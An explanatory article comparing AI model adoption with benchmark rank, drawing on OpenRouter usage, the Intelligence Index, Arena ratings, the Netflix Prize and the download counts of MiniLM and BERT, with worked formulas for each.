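# Why commercially influential AI models are not the best benchmark performers

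## What leaderboards rank and how adoption is counted

People who build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) models commonly compare them by test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. Adoption is how much people use a model or build on it. Adoption is only loosely related to test results, and the most widely adopted models are often not the ones that score highest.

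OpenRouter passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models and publishes how much text each one handles. It measures text in tokens, the units a language model reads and writes (often a word or part of one). Over seven days in late October 2026, OpenRouter counted 35.4 trillion tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 8.23 trillion for Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic. The DeepSeek model handled more than four times as much text despite scoring much lower on a benchmark. On 27 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index with 58 points and gave the DeepSeek model 32. A month later, the gap in use had grown. For the week of 23 to 29 November, Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek，刷新纪录*, reported 100 trillion tokens for the DeepSeek model and 6.55 trillion for Opus 5.5. The whole platform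 processed 252 trillion tokens that week, so the DeepSeek model's token share (its part of all tokens on the platform) was about 40 percent.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Opus 5.5 is closed, so customers can use it only through Anthropic's service or a licensed partner's.

### From answers to a score

Benchmarks score answers in different ways. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Another language model compares each answer with the reference answer, and the score is the share that match (68 percent for Opus 5.5 in October 2026). FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, each requiring a change to a real open-source program. An attempt that fails any check marked as blocking scores zero.

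An index averages several benchmarks. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index uses nine, and the formula is a plain weighted average:

$$\text{Index} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_9 s_9$$

Here each $s$ is a model's score on one test, each $w$ is that test's weight, and the weights add up to 1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, office work, coding, science and general questions each get a quarter of the total weight, and individual tests get between 5 and 15 percent.

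In the example above, a single test accounts for over a quarter of the 26-point gap between the two models. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, has a weight of 15 percent in the index. Opus 5.5 scored 59 percent on it and the DeepSeek model scored 13 percent. Multiplying that 46-point difference by 0.15 gives 6.9 index points. FrontierCode has the same weight, but the scores were closer, at 46 and 28 percent, so it adds only 2.7 points.

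Changing the tests in the index can greatly change how models compare. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5. No model led on all nine tests. Opus 5.5 led on three, and five other models split the remaining six.

One model can also have several scores, because many current models let the customer choose how much effort to spend on a task. Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5.5, the top model, at 58 points on the highest setting, at a cost of $10.04 per task, and at 35 points on the lowest, at $0.98. The lower score is only 3 points above that of DeepSeek's model at full effort. Customers who turn the effort down to save money don't get the performance that ranked first.

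### From votes to a rating

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two models whose names Arena hides, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Arena then gives each model a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On the scale familiar from chess, where players call the number an Elo rating, the formula is:

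$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If model A is rated 1500 and model B is rated 1400, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is then 1/1.56, or 64 percent. B might rank many places lower on the leaderboard but would still win about 36 votes in 100. With a gap of 20 points, A's chance drops to 53 percent, an advantage most users would struggle to notice.

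Arena first updated ratings after each vote, as chess federations do after each game, a method that suits players whose strength changes over time. In late 2023 it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. This model uses all the votes together to find the ratings that make the observed results most probable. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the research paper on the platform, sets out the statistics. The method also lets Arena correct for features of an answer other than its content, a correction that Arena's *FAQ* calls style control.

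Such corrections make old and new ratings hard to compare. After Arena made style control the default in May 2025, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) had to add 59.2 points to every earlier rating to draw a continuous line. Developers have also found ways to game the ranking, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. Arena voters see two answers without their prices, so ratings don't measure whether the better answer was worth paying for.

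### Which scores developers report

Buyers often see benchmark scores in the developer's own announcement. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 large developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025, and found 231 different ones. Of these, 63.2 percent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

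Developers also categorized the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created.

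Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work mainly as marketing. Their data show that developers pick and relabel tests, but not why. Marketing doesn't explain all of the turnover, since developers also needed new tests once models began to carry out long tasks with software tools. The study also covers just one year and leaves out the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. Still, it gives a good reason to distrust "best on benchmarks" when the only source is an announcement. A fair comparison requires the same test to be run in the same way on both models, preferably by someone other than their developers.

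### Five ways to count adoption

The number of users is the easiest measure of adoption to understand, but it gives a person who asks one question a week the same weight as a programmer who uses a model all day, and one business account may represent thousands of people. Most people also use an app or website that may send their questions to several models. The user count then covers the whole product, and nobody outside the company can divide it among the models.

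Token counts measure the volume of work. OpenRouter adds up the tokens in the prompt and the reply, and the reply includes any hidden reasoning, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). A wordy model therefore uses more tokens for the same job, and so does a programming tool that resends the same files to the model at every step. Counting requests can produce a different ranking. In the week of 19 October 2026, the model Jev 1.13 had 603 million requests in OpenRouter's 10,000-token bracket, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, but Jev was not among the ten models with the most tokens.

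Free offers also increase token counts. When the free period for MiniMax M3.1 Flash ended in late October 2026, its weekly volume fell about 55 percent, from 13.7 trillion to 6.23 trillion tokens, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜*.

OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. A company that has settled on one supplier has little need for a service for switching between them, so OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how readily the average customer moves to a cheaper model. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, call the platform a representative lens on how people use language models. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* describes the figures more cautiously, as traffic through OpenRouter rather than the whole market, and that caution seems right. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* notes that the figures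 exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, companies' private installations and consumer apps.

Ranking models by revenue instead of tokens can reverse their order, because prices differ. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 led OpenRouter with 65 trillion tokens, while Opus 5.5 had roughly 7 trillion (estimated from Liu's figures for the following week). But Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, found that Opus 5.5 came first in spending on writing code, with 22 percent, and DeepSeek's model came sixth, with 5.2 percent. Writing code made up 16.2 percent of all spending on the platform. The comparison isn't exact, since the token figures cover every kind of work. A model with about a ninth of another's tokens brings in more money if its average price per token is more than about nine times as high.

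Revenue is also an incomplete measure of adoption because it leaves out free use and models that companies run on their own machines. Other firms can sell access to open-weight models too, so a developer may earn much less than customers spend on its model.

Download counts are available only for open-weight models, mostly from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish them. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the server for the model's file. An automated software test that fetches the file every night therefore adds a download each time. A company that fetches the file once and answers millions of customers' requests from a stored copy adds only one. Automated testing favours small models, which are quick to fetch and handy for tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

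Lambert and Brand argue that downloads nonetheless move together with the other measures. Their data support this for broad trends, such as the rise of Chinese models, but downloads are less reliable for ranking particular developers. In early 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models led by a wide margin in downloads, while DeepSeek led among open-weight models in tokens on OpenRouter.

The last measure is the number of derivative models. A derivative is a published model that someone has adapted, whether by fine-tuning (training it further on new data to suit a task) or by another method. Uploaders on Hugging Face can tag a model with the name of its parent, which lets researchers count derivatives. Many uploads are experiments that nobody uses, and some are spam. Lambert and Brand excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that had only been repackaged to run on home computers, but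 their count still included a burst of spam from June 2024. The count also misses adapted models that companies keep to themselves. It is better evidence of what developers choose to build on than of what the public uses.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest version of the claim is that the most used model is not ranked first. One dated usage table and one dated leaderboard can prove this, provided that they cover the same period and their measures are specified. The figures from October 2026 show it for usage measured in tokens on OpenRouter.

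Saying that rank does not predict use at all is a much stronger claim. To support it, one would need scores and usage for many models, including the many that hardly anyone uses, and would have to show that higher scorers don't tend to attract more use once price and age are taken into account. Famous successes alone can't settle this, because they exclude the models that failed for being bad. The OpenRouter example hints that rank does predict use to some extent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was far behind Opus 5.5, but on 27 October it shared the highest score of any model whose weights were already public. Customers who wanted a model with public weights may well have picked it for its score.

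The claim that a worse model displaced a better one is about change over time. It requires evidence that people who had used the better model, or would otherwise have chosen it, took the worse one for the same work. A rising share is not enough, because a newcomer can take a large share of a fast-growing market without any rival losing a customer. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 7.18 trillion tokens in late November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later. In the October week of the opening example, use of Opus 5.5 itself rose by 27 percent.

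Some of the DeepSeek model's growth replaced use of its predecessor. In the week to 1 November it grew by 43 percent, but DoNews calculated that the old and new versions together grew by 22 percent. The claim that a model is worse also needs its own evidence, from a test that resembles the work in question.

### Possible causes

Price is the obvious candidate to explain why some models are used more than those with higher benchmark scores. Economists measure its effect as price elasticity, the percentage change in use that follows a one percent change in price. If price is the cause, use should rise sharply after a price cut and fall when a free offer ends, as it did for MiniMax.

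Ease of use can matter as much. It includes how simple a product is for a newcomer and, for existing customers, the money, work and risk involved in switching models. DeepSeek kept the same interface for its October update, so customers had no code to rewrite, and DoNews gives this as one reason they moved so fast.

Open weights let a company keep its data on its own machines and let competing hosts bid down the price. They don't guarantee easy fine-tuning, because a model can be free to download but too large for most people to retrain. Timing may explain other cases, since users can build tools and habits around the first model to arrive, making it harder for a better one released a year later to replace it.

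The remaining possible explanation is that the leaderboard measured something users did not much need. Science makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index. In Liu's breakdown of OpenRouter spending in November 2026, software accounted for 40.2 percent, data processing for 20.8 percent and information tasks for 14.7 percent, followed by writing, assistance and creative work. Science was not one of these six categories, though some of them may include scientific work.

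These causes tend to occur together. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was cheap, had open weights and worked with software customers already used, so its success alone doesn't show which of the three mattered most. Separating their effects requires cases where only one was present.

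## The Netflix Prize: a winning entry that was never put into service

The Netflix Prize was a public contest, held from 2006 to 2009, to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, paid the winning team $1 million and received a licence to use its method, but never put the full entry into service. Netflix had already paid for the method, so its price can't explain that decision.

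Netflix customers rated films from one to five stars, and a program called Cinematch used the ratings to suggest what to rent next. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010) recounts the contest from the perspective of a member of the second-placed team. According to Sill, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, spent the Christmas of 2005 trying to improve Cinematch with spreadsheets and gave up. On 2 October 2006 the company offered the prize to whoever could predict ratings at least 10 percent more accurately than Cinematch.

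Contestants could download about 100 million ratings that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films and television series. They had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix kept secret. Netflix showed scores on half of these, the quiz set, on a public leaderboard, but awarded the prize based on scores on the other half, the test set, which only Netflix could see. Keeping the test scores secret made it harder to win by adjusting an entry to the leaderboard.

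### How Netflix scored the entries

The contest's measure was root mean squared error (RMSE), for which lower is better:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_n^2}{n}}$$

Each $e$ is the difference between a true rating and the predicted one, and $n$ is the number of ratings. Suppose a customer gave three films 4, 3 and 5 stars, and a program predicted 3.5, 3 and 4. The errors are 0.5, 0 and 1. Their squares are 0.25, 0 and 1, which average 0.417, and the square root of that is 0.65. This is higher than the average error of half a star because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

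Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the test set, roughly 10 percent better than a program that predicts each film's average rating, which scores about 1.05. The contest's target was 0.8572, a further improvement of about 10 percent.

### Matrix factorization

The data formed a grid with a row for each customer and a column for each film. Only about 1.2 percent of its 8.5 billion cells contained a rating. Matrix factorization gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers, called factors, and uses them to estimate any missing rating. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009), by Koren, Bell and Volinsky, explains the method. All three belonged to the winning team.

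The calculation starts from averages. In their example, the average rating across all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a critical customer called Joe gives 0.3 stars less than the average customer. The first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

The factors then adjust this estimate to Joe's taste. The system multiplies each of Joe's factors by the matching factor of the film and adds up the results. If Joe's factors are −0.5 and 0.2 and the film's are 0.8 and 0.5, the products are −0.4 and 0.1. They add up to −0.3, and the prediction drops to 3.6. In symbols:

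$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i \cdot p_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_i$ and $b_u$ are the adjustments for the film and the customer, and $q_i$ and $p_u$ are their lists of factors.

Nobody chooses the factors by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values and goes through the known ratings one at a time. For each rating, the system subtracts the prediction from the true value to get the error $e$, then shifts both lists slightly:

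$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,(e\,p_u - \lambda q_i) \qquad p_u \leftarrow p_u + \gamma\,(e\,q_i - \lambda p_u)$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the step size. If Joe gave *Titanic* 3 stars, the error is −0.6. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at zero, Joe's factors move to −0.548 and 0.17 and the film's to 0.83 and 0.488. The new prediction is 3.53, slightly closer to his actual rating. Setting $\lambda$ above zero pulls all factors towards zero, which limits how much a few ratings can affect a customer's factors.

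After many passes, films that appeal to the same people end up with similar factors. In the Netflix data, Koren and colleagues found that one factor separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from more serious films with strong female leads.

Contestants learned this training method largely from Brandyn Webb, a programmer who competed as Simon Funk. Webb reached fourth place and described the method on a personal website in December 2006.

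The restricted Boltzmann machine, another successful method, is a small neural network with two layers. One layer holds a customer's ratings. The other holds hidden units, which switch on with probabilities that depend on those ratings and together summarize the customer's taste. The network then runs from the hidden units back to the ratings to predict how the customer would rate other films.

### Why blending lowered the error

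Blending means combining the predictions of several models, and it helps when the models make different mistakes. In the three-film example, the true ratings were 4, 3 and 5, and the first program predicted 3.5, 3 and 4. Suppose a second program predicts 5, 3.5 and 5, which also gives an RMSE of 0.65. Averaging the two predictions for each film gives 4.25, 3.25 and 4.5. The RMSE of these averages is only 0.35, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

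Real models agree much more than these two. For two equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, a plain average has this error:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{blend}} = \text{RMSE} \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

*Content-boosted Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2012) quotes scores of 0.9167 for matrix factorization, 0.9174 for a method that compares similar films, and 0.8982 for the two combined. Simply averaging the two methods' predictions would produce that gain if their errors had a correlation of about 0.92. Some of the shared error is unavoidable because people's ratings vary randomly in ways no model can predict.

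Contestants usually gave the models unequal weights, chosen by linear regression. Even a bad model could improve the blend. Sill describes one that used only the day of the week, since customers gave lower ratings on Mondays. Its predictions were terrible, but it picked up a small effect that the other models had missed. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) explains that part of the winning team went further and trained models to improve the blend instead of to be accurate alone.

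Most of the gain came from the first few models. *BellKor algorithm overview* (2008), a blog post about the team that led after the first year, gives the team's scores for blends of 3 and 11 results. *Big & Personal*, a 2013 paper by Amatriain from inside Netflix, gives the scores for single models. The last column compares each score with Cinematch's 0.9514 on the quiz set.

| Entry | RMSE | Improvement |
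|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machine alone | 0.8990 | 5.5% |
| Matrix factorization alone | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| Blend of those two | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| Blend of 3 results | 0.8793 | 7.6% |
| Blend of 11 results | about 0.875 | 8% |
| 2007 leader, 107 results | 0.8712 | 8.43% |
| 2009 winner, about 820 results | 0.8554 | 10.09% |

Blending 107 results instead of 11 added less than half a percentage point. The larger step to the 2009 winner came from both blending and new patterns that teams had found in the data, such as changes in a customer's ratings over time.

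### What Netflix used

Each year without a winner, Netflix paid $50,000 to the leading team, provided it had improved enough and published its method. BellKor, a team at AT&T Labs, won the first of these progress prizes in 2007 and reported more than 2,000 hours of work on its 107 algorithms. Netflix took two of them, matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine. According to Amatriain, both needed reworking because they could handle only 100 million ratings, when Netflix had more than 5 billion, and could not adapt as customers added new ones. Netflix solved these problems and put both algorithms into service, and they were still running in 2013.

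BellKor later merged with two other teams as BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. In July 2009 their joint entry scored 0.8567 on the test set, 10.06 percent better than Cinematch. A rival team, The Ensemble, finished first on the public leaderboard by 0.0001 but tied on the test set, and lost because it had submitted about 20 minutes later.

Netflix evaluated some of the new methods in the winning entry but did not adopt them. Amatriain writes that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". This is plausible given the figures in the table, since two algorithms had already delivered about three quarters of the winner's improvement and the rest amounted to roughly 0.02 on a five-star scale.

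The remainder would have required a lot of computing. One part of the winning team had to train 34 models for each of ten of its predictors, and then train them all again, on a cluster of 34 computers. Netflix's system also made about 30 billion predictions a day, according to NISS's *Bell and Volinsky Part of AT&T Team that Won $1Million from Netflix*, so any slow component would have been expensive to run. In December 2007, *BellKor ensemble for recommendations* had already questioned whether anyone could apply such a complicated blend elsewhere.

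Netflix hasn't published the gain it measured or its estimate of the cost, so outsiders can't check the calculation. It also ran the evaluation on stored data, which can't show whether customers would have noticed the difference. Koren argued during the contest that even a 1 percent improvement in RMSE could noticeably change which ten films the system ranked highest for a customer.

### From predicting ratings to ranking films

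Netflix gave a second reason in a 2012 blog post, which Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* quotes. The company had begun streaming films in 2007. DVD customers chose carefully, because a film took days to arrive and more than a day to exchange. Streaming customers wanted something to watch immediately and could try several films in an evening. Netflix could also see whether they finished a film, so it depended less on their star ratings.

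The task became putting the right films at the top of the screen, and RMSE is a poor measure of that. Suppose a customer would rate two films 5 and 4. A program that predicts 4.4 and 4.5 has an RMSE of 0.55 but puts them in the wrong order. Another that predicts 4 and 3 has a worse RMSE, 1.0, but gets the order right. Amatriain describes a simple ranking formula that adds a film's popularity to its predicted rating, with a weight on each. Netflix improved on it greatly by adding other information, so the predicted rating, which contestants had spent three years refining, became one of many inputs.

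The timing suggests that streaming mattered less in 2009 than the later explanation implies. In its press release of 21 September 2009, Netflix still called itself an online rental service and said that accurately predicting what members would love was a key part of that service. It also announced a second $1 million contest, about customers who seldom rated films. *Recommender Systems* (2012) reports that Netflix cancelled that contest after a customer sued. The engineering problem, however, existed from the day the winning entry arrived. The move to streaming probably made it easier for Netflix never to reconsider using the entry. Netflix eventually replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

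Sill's account and Netflix's can both be right about the techniques, though they seem to contradict each other. According to Sill, Cinematch had adopted many of the techniques in the winning solution, and customer loyalty had risen as a result. The winning entry included matrix factorization and restricted Boltzmann machines, which Netflix had already taken from the 2007 entry. Amatriain, writing from inside the company, is the better source on whether Netflix used the complete blend.

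### What spread from the contest

The contest did have a practical effect. By August 2009, Koren and colleagues were describing matrix factorization as a dominant method for recommending products from past behaviour. They had helped develop it and had an interest in its success, but *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, a 2012 review, also judged it arguably the most effective single method for the task. The basic idea was older than the contest, but contestants added a practical way to train such models on a huge, mostly empty grid of ratings, and evidence that they beat the established methods.

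*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) reran the leading methods on ML10M, a different collection of film ratings, and found that the best ones from the Netflix Prize were also the best there. Research papers using ML10M had been a less reliable guide to which methods were best. The study suggests that the prize worked better because it rewarded low error however a team achieved it, so contestants kept improving existing methods instead of only proposing new ones. But the study measured only how accurately the methods predicted ratings, so it can't show that better predictions led people to films they enjoyed more.

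Blending also led to simpler models, because teams could study which models improved a blend and build the same effects into one model. Sill reports that Pragmatic Theory, a two-person team that later joined the winners, reached 0.8713 with a single model. BellKor had needed to blend 107 results to reach almost exactly the same score in 2007.

Other companies could use these advances because the rules required prizewinners to publish their methods. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) includes an interview with Tom Conrad, chief technical officer of the internet radio company Pandora. Conrad said that Pandora, which relied on musicians to classify its songs, had already built some of the contest's ideas into its system.

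## BERT and MiniLM: small, old text models that are still downloaded most

The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text model from 2021. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, reports 255.4 million downloads in the 30 days before 9 July, or 9.1 percent of downloads among the site's top 3,000 models. Programs use MiniLM to find passages with similar meanings, not to write text or answer questions. Newer models are better at finding such passages, and many of them are also free to download, so a low price alone can't explain MiniLM's lead.

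MiniLM shares its basic design with BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is also still heavily used. Its most common version had 58 million downloads in September 2026, according to *BERT-base-uncased, Electra, and why fill-mask models lead production NLP downloads* (morinaga, 2026).

### How BERT turns text into numbers

BERT is an encoder, a neural network that reads a whole text at once and produces a list of numbers for each token instead of writing new text. The numbers for a word depend on the words around it, so "bank" gets different numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan".

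Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced BERT in 2018 and trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The main exercise was to guess missing words. In "The doctor wrote a ___ for antibiotics", the words on both sides of the gap suggest "prescription". The training program picked 15 percent of the tokens at random. It replaced most of these with a blank marker and a tenth with random tokens, and left another tenth unchanged, so the network couldn't rely on every visible word being correct. In a second exercise, BERT predicted whether one passage followed another in the original text.

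This training was expensive, but Google had to do it only once. To sort customers' emails, a developer can add a small output layer to the finished network and fine-tune it on a few thousand labelled emails. BERT's common version has only 110 million parameters, so it can run without a graphics processor.

### How embeddings find similar sentences

BERT can compare two sentences by reading them together, but this is very slow for a large collection. Reimers and Gurevych estimated in *Sentence-BERT* (2019) that BERT would need about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, because there are about 50 million possible pairs.

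They cut this to about five seconds by using embeddings. An embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole text. A program computes it once and stores it, and comparing two stored lists takes only simple arithmetic. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two per sentence are enough to show the method:

- "I forgot my password": (0.6, 0.8)
- "How to recover a locked account": (0.8, 0.6)
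- "Opening hours on public holidays": (−0.8, 0.6)

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_n b_n}{|a|\,|b|}$$

All three lists in the example have a length of 1, so the denominator is 1. The first two sentences have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The first and third have a similarity of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. A search for "I forgot my password" therefore returns the page on locked accounts, although the two share no words.

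### From a large encoder to a small one

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Microsoft developed the version behind MiniLM in 2020. In their version, the student learns to match the teacher's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", the teacher might put 0.7 of the weight for "it" on "dog". If the student puts only 0.4 there, training adjusts its parameters to narrow the difference.

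Earlier methods trained the student to match the teacher at every layer. Developers later got better results by focusing on the last layer, according to MongoDB's *LEAF* (2025), a blog post about the database company's own distilled models. Matching only the last layer also lets the student have fewer layers than its teacher.

Microsoft's student model had 12 layers. Nils Reimers, who co-invented Sentence-BERT, kept every second layer, which left six (the "L6" in the name). In 2021 a team at a Hugging Face community event trained this smaller network on more than a billion pairs of related texts, such as questions with their answers and Reddit comments with their replies.

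Each training step used 1,024 pairs. For the first text of each pair, the model had to pick out the real partner from all 1,024 second texts. Where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between first text $i$ and second text $j$, the model gives the right partner this probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{20 s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{20 s_{ij}}}$$

Suppose there are only two candidates, and the right one has a similarity of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.6. The right one's probability is then 88 percent. If training lowers the wrong one's similarity to 0.4, that probability rises to 99.8 percent. Over many steps, the embeddings of related texts become similar and those of unrelated texts move apart. The finished model has 22.7 million parameters and represents any text with 384 numbers.

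### How far newer models have moved ahead

BERT quickly lost its lead on the standard tests. In October 2018 its larger version scored 80.5 on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. That was 7.7 points above the previous best. By July 2019 Facebook's RoBERTa, which used BERT's design but trained for longer on about ten times as much text, had reached 88.5, above the human baseline of 87.1. Researchers had introduced a harder set, SuperGLUE, that May, as the best models approached the human score. BERT scored 69.0 on it, and people scored 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score in January 2021, with 90.3.

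Benchmark averages predict poorly how much a better model will help with one narrow task. If a fine-tuned BERT already sorts 97 of every 100 emails correctly, a better encoder can fix at most three more, and someone has to fine-tune and test the new model.

The main benchmark for embeddings is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which includes tasks such as classifying texts, grouping them and retrieving relevant documents. Its maintainers keep a separate leaderboard for older results because scores from different versions aren't comparable. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 64.6 on the original English version and 66.43 on version 2, although the model hadn't changed.

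The scores below are all for version 2 of the English benchmark. Alibaba reported the Qwen3-Embedding-8B score in June 2025, and the others come from MongoDB.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 23 million | 59.03 |
| e5-small-v2 | 33 million | 61.32 |
| gte-small | 33 million | 63.22 |
| mdbr-leaf-mt (MongoDB) | 23 million | 63.97 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | undisclosed | 66.43 |
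| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 8 billion | 75.22 |

MiniLM does worst at retrieval. On BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests, it scores 41.95 and OpenAI's model scores 55.43, according to MongoDB. BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s, scores 41.14. Many BEIR tests use specialised documents, on subjects such as medicine and finance, that are longer than the texts MiniLM trained on. It probably does better on short, everyday sentences, but a company that uses it to search long documents may get results little better than those of keyword search.

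### What a larger model costs

Programs usually store each number in an embedding as four bytes. For ten million texts, MiniLM's embeddings take up:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 384 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 15.4 \text{ GB}$$

Qwen3-Embedding-8B produces up to 4,096 numbers per text, which comes to about 164 GB. A collection that size needs a server, while MiniLM's fits in the memory of a well-equipped laptop. Qwen's model can produce shorter lists, but it still has about 350 times as many parameters as MiniLM, so each text takes hundreds of times as much calculation.

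MongoDB's own 23-million-parameter models encoded about 20 documents a second when the company tested them on a rented machine with two virtual processors. At that rate, ten million documents take just under six days. If the time grew in proportion to parameter count, Qwen's model would need more than five years on the same machine, which is why companies run models that large on graphics processors.

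This is a good reason to choose MiniLM over a model with billions of parameters, but it doesn't explain why people choose MiniLM over gte-small, which is free, also produces 384 numbers per text, and scores four points higher with only 10 million more parameters.

### Why changing models means encoding everything again

One reason is that switching models means encoding every stored document again. Each model arranges its embeddings in its own way, so the 50th number from one model has nothing to do with the 50th number from another. If a company encodes its customers' searches with a new model but keeps its documents' old embeddings, the similarities between them are meaningless. MongoDB notes that even different sizes of model within one family have this problem. It trained its own small models to produce embeddings compatible with those of their larger teachers, but that doesn't help a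 company whose documents were encoded with MiniLM.

Processing ten million texts with another small model takes six days on a small rented machine and costs a few tens of dollars. The rest of the work probably matters more, because the company must still have the original texts, keep the old system running during the change, and check that search results have improved.

A program that switches from MiniLM to another model may also need new settings. Suppose it treats two support tickets as duplicates when their similarity exceeds 0.7, a threshold someone chose by testing MiniLM. Similarities from e5-small-v2 mostly fall between 0.7 and 1, according to its developers. If the program switched to that model and kept the old threshold, it would mark almost every pair of tickets as duplicates.

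### Downloads, likes and size in 2026

Hugging Face users can "like" a model as well as download it. The company's summer 2026 report compared the year's 25 most downloaded models with the 25 most liked and found only one on both lists, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). MiniLM had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of the year but only 5,156 likes, or one for every 300,000 downloads. Kimi K3, a huge Chinese model released in July, had one like for every 60 downloads.

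theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* concludes that likes follow big launches, while downloads go to models that companies have already built into their products. That fits the figures, but part of the gap is mechanical, since a person can like a model only once and a program can download it every day.

No model published in 2026 made the top 25 by downloads, and the summer report dates 13 of the 25 to 2022. Some of those 13 are probably older, because Hugging Face began storing creation dates in March 2022 and assigns that month to everything uploaded earlier, including BERT and MiniLM.

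Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. Hugging Face's spring report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. A minority of very large models pulled up the average, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

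Downloads are also highly concentrated, though the two reports give different figures. The summer report found that 1.5 percent of the site's models received 99.2 percent of downloads, and that 85.6 percent had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. The spring report had put that last figure at about half. The reports must have counted differently, because lifetime totals can't fall, and these figures would mean that the number of models with at least 200 downloads had more than halved within months.

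The spring report also attributes 49.6 percent of all downloads to the top 200 models. This looks like a misreading of *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), which gives that percentage for the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week since 2020. In Friedman's July snapshot, 100 models had 53.4 percent of the downloads among the top 3,000.

### How much of the count is automatic

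MiniLM's download total may reflect automatic requests by software more than people's choices. Friedman explains that Hugging Face's count includes requests that only check whether a file has changed. Hugging Face's software normally makes this check whenever a program loads a model, even if the model is already on the computer.

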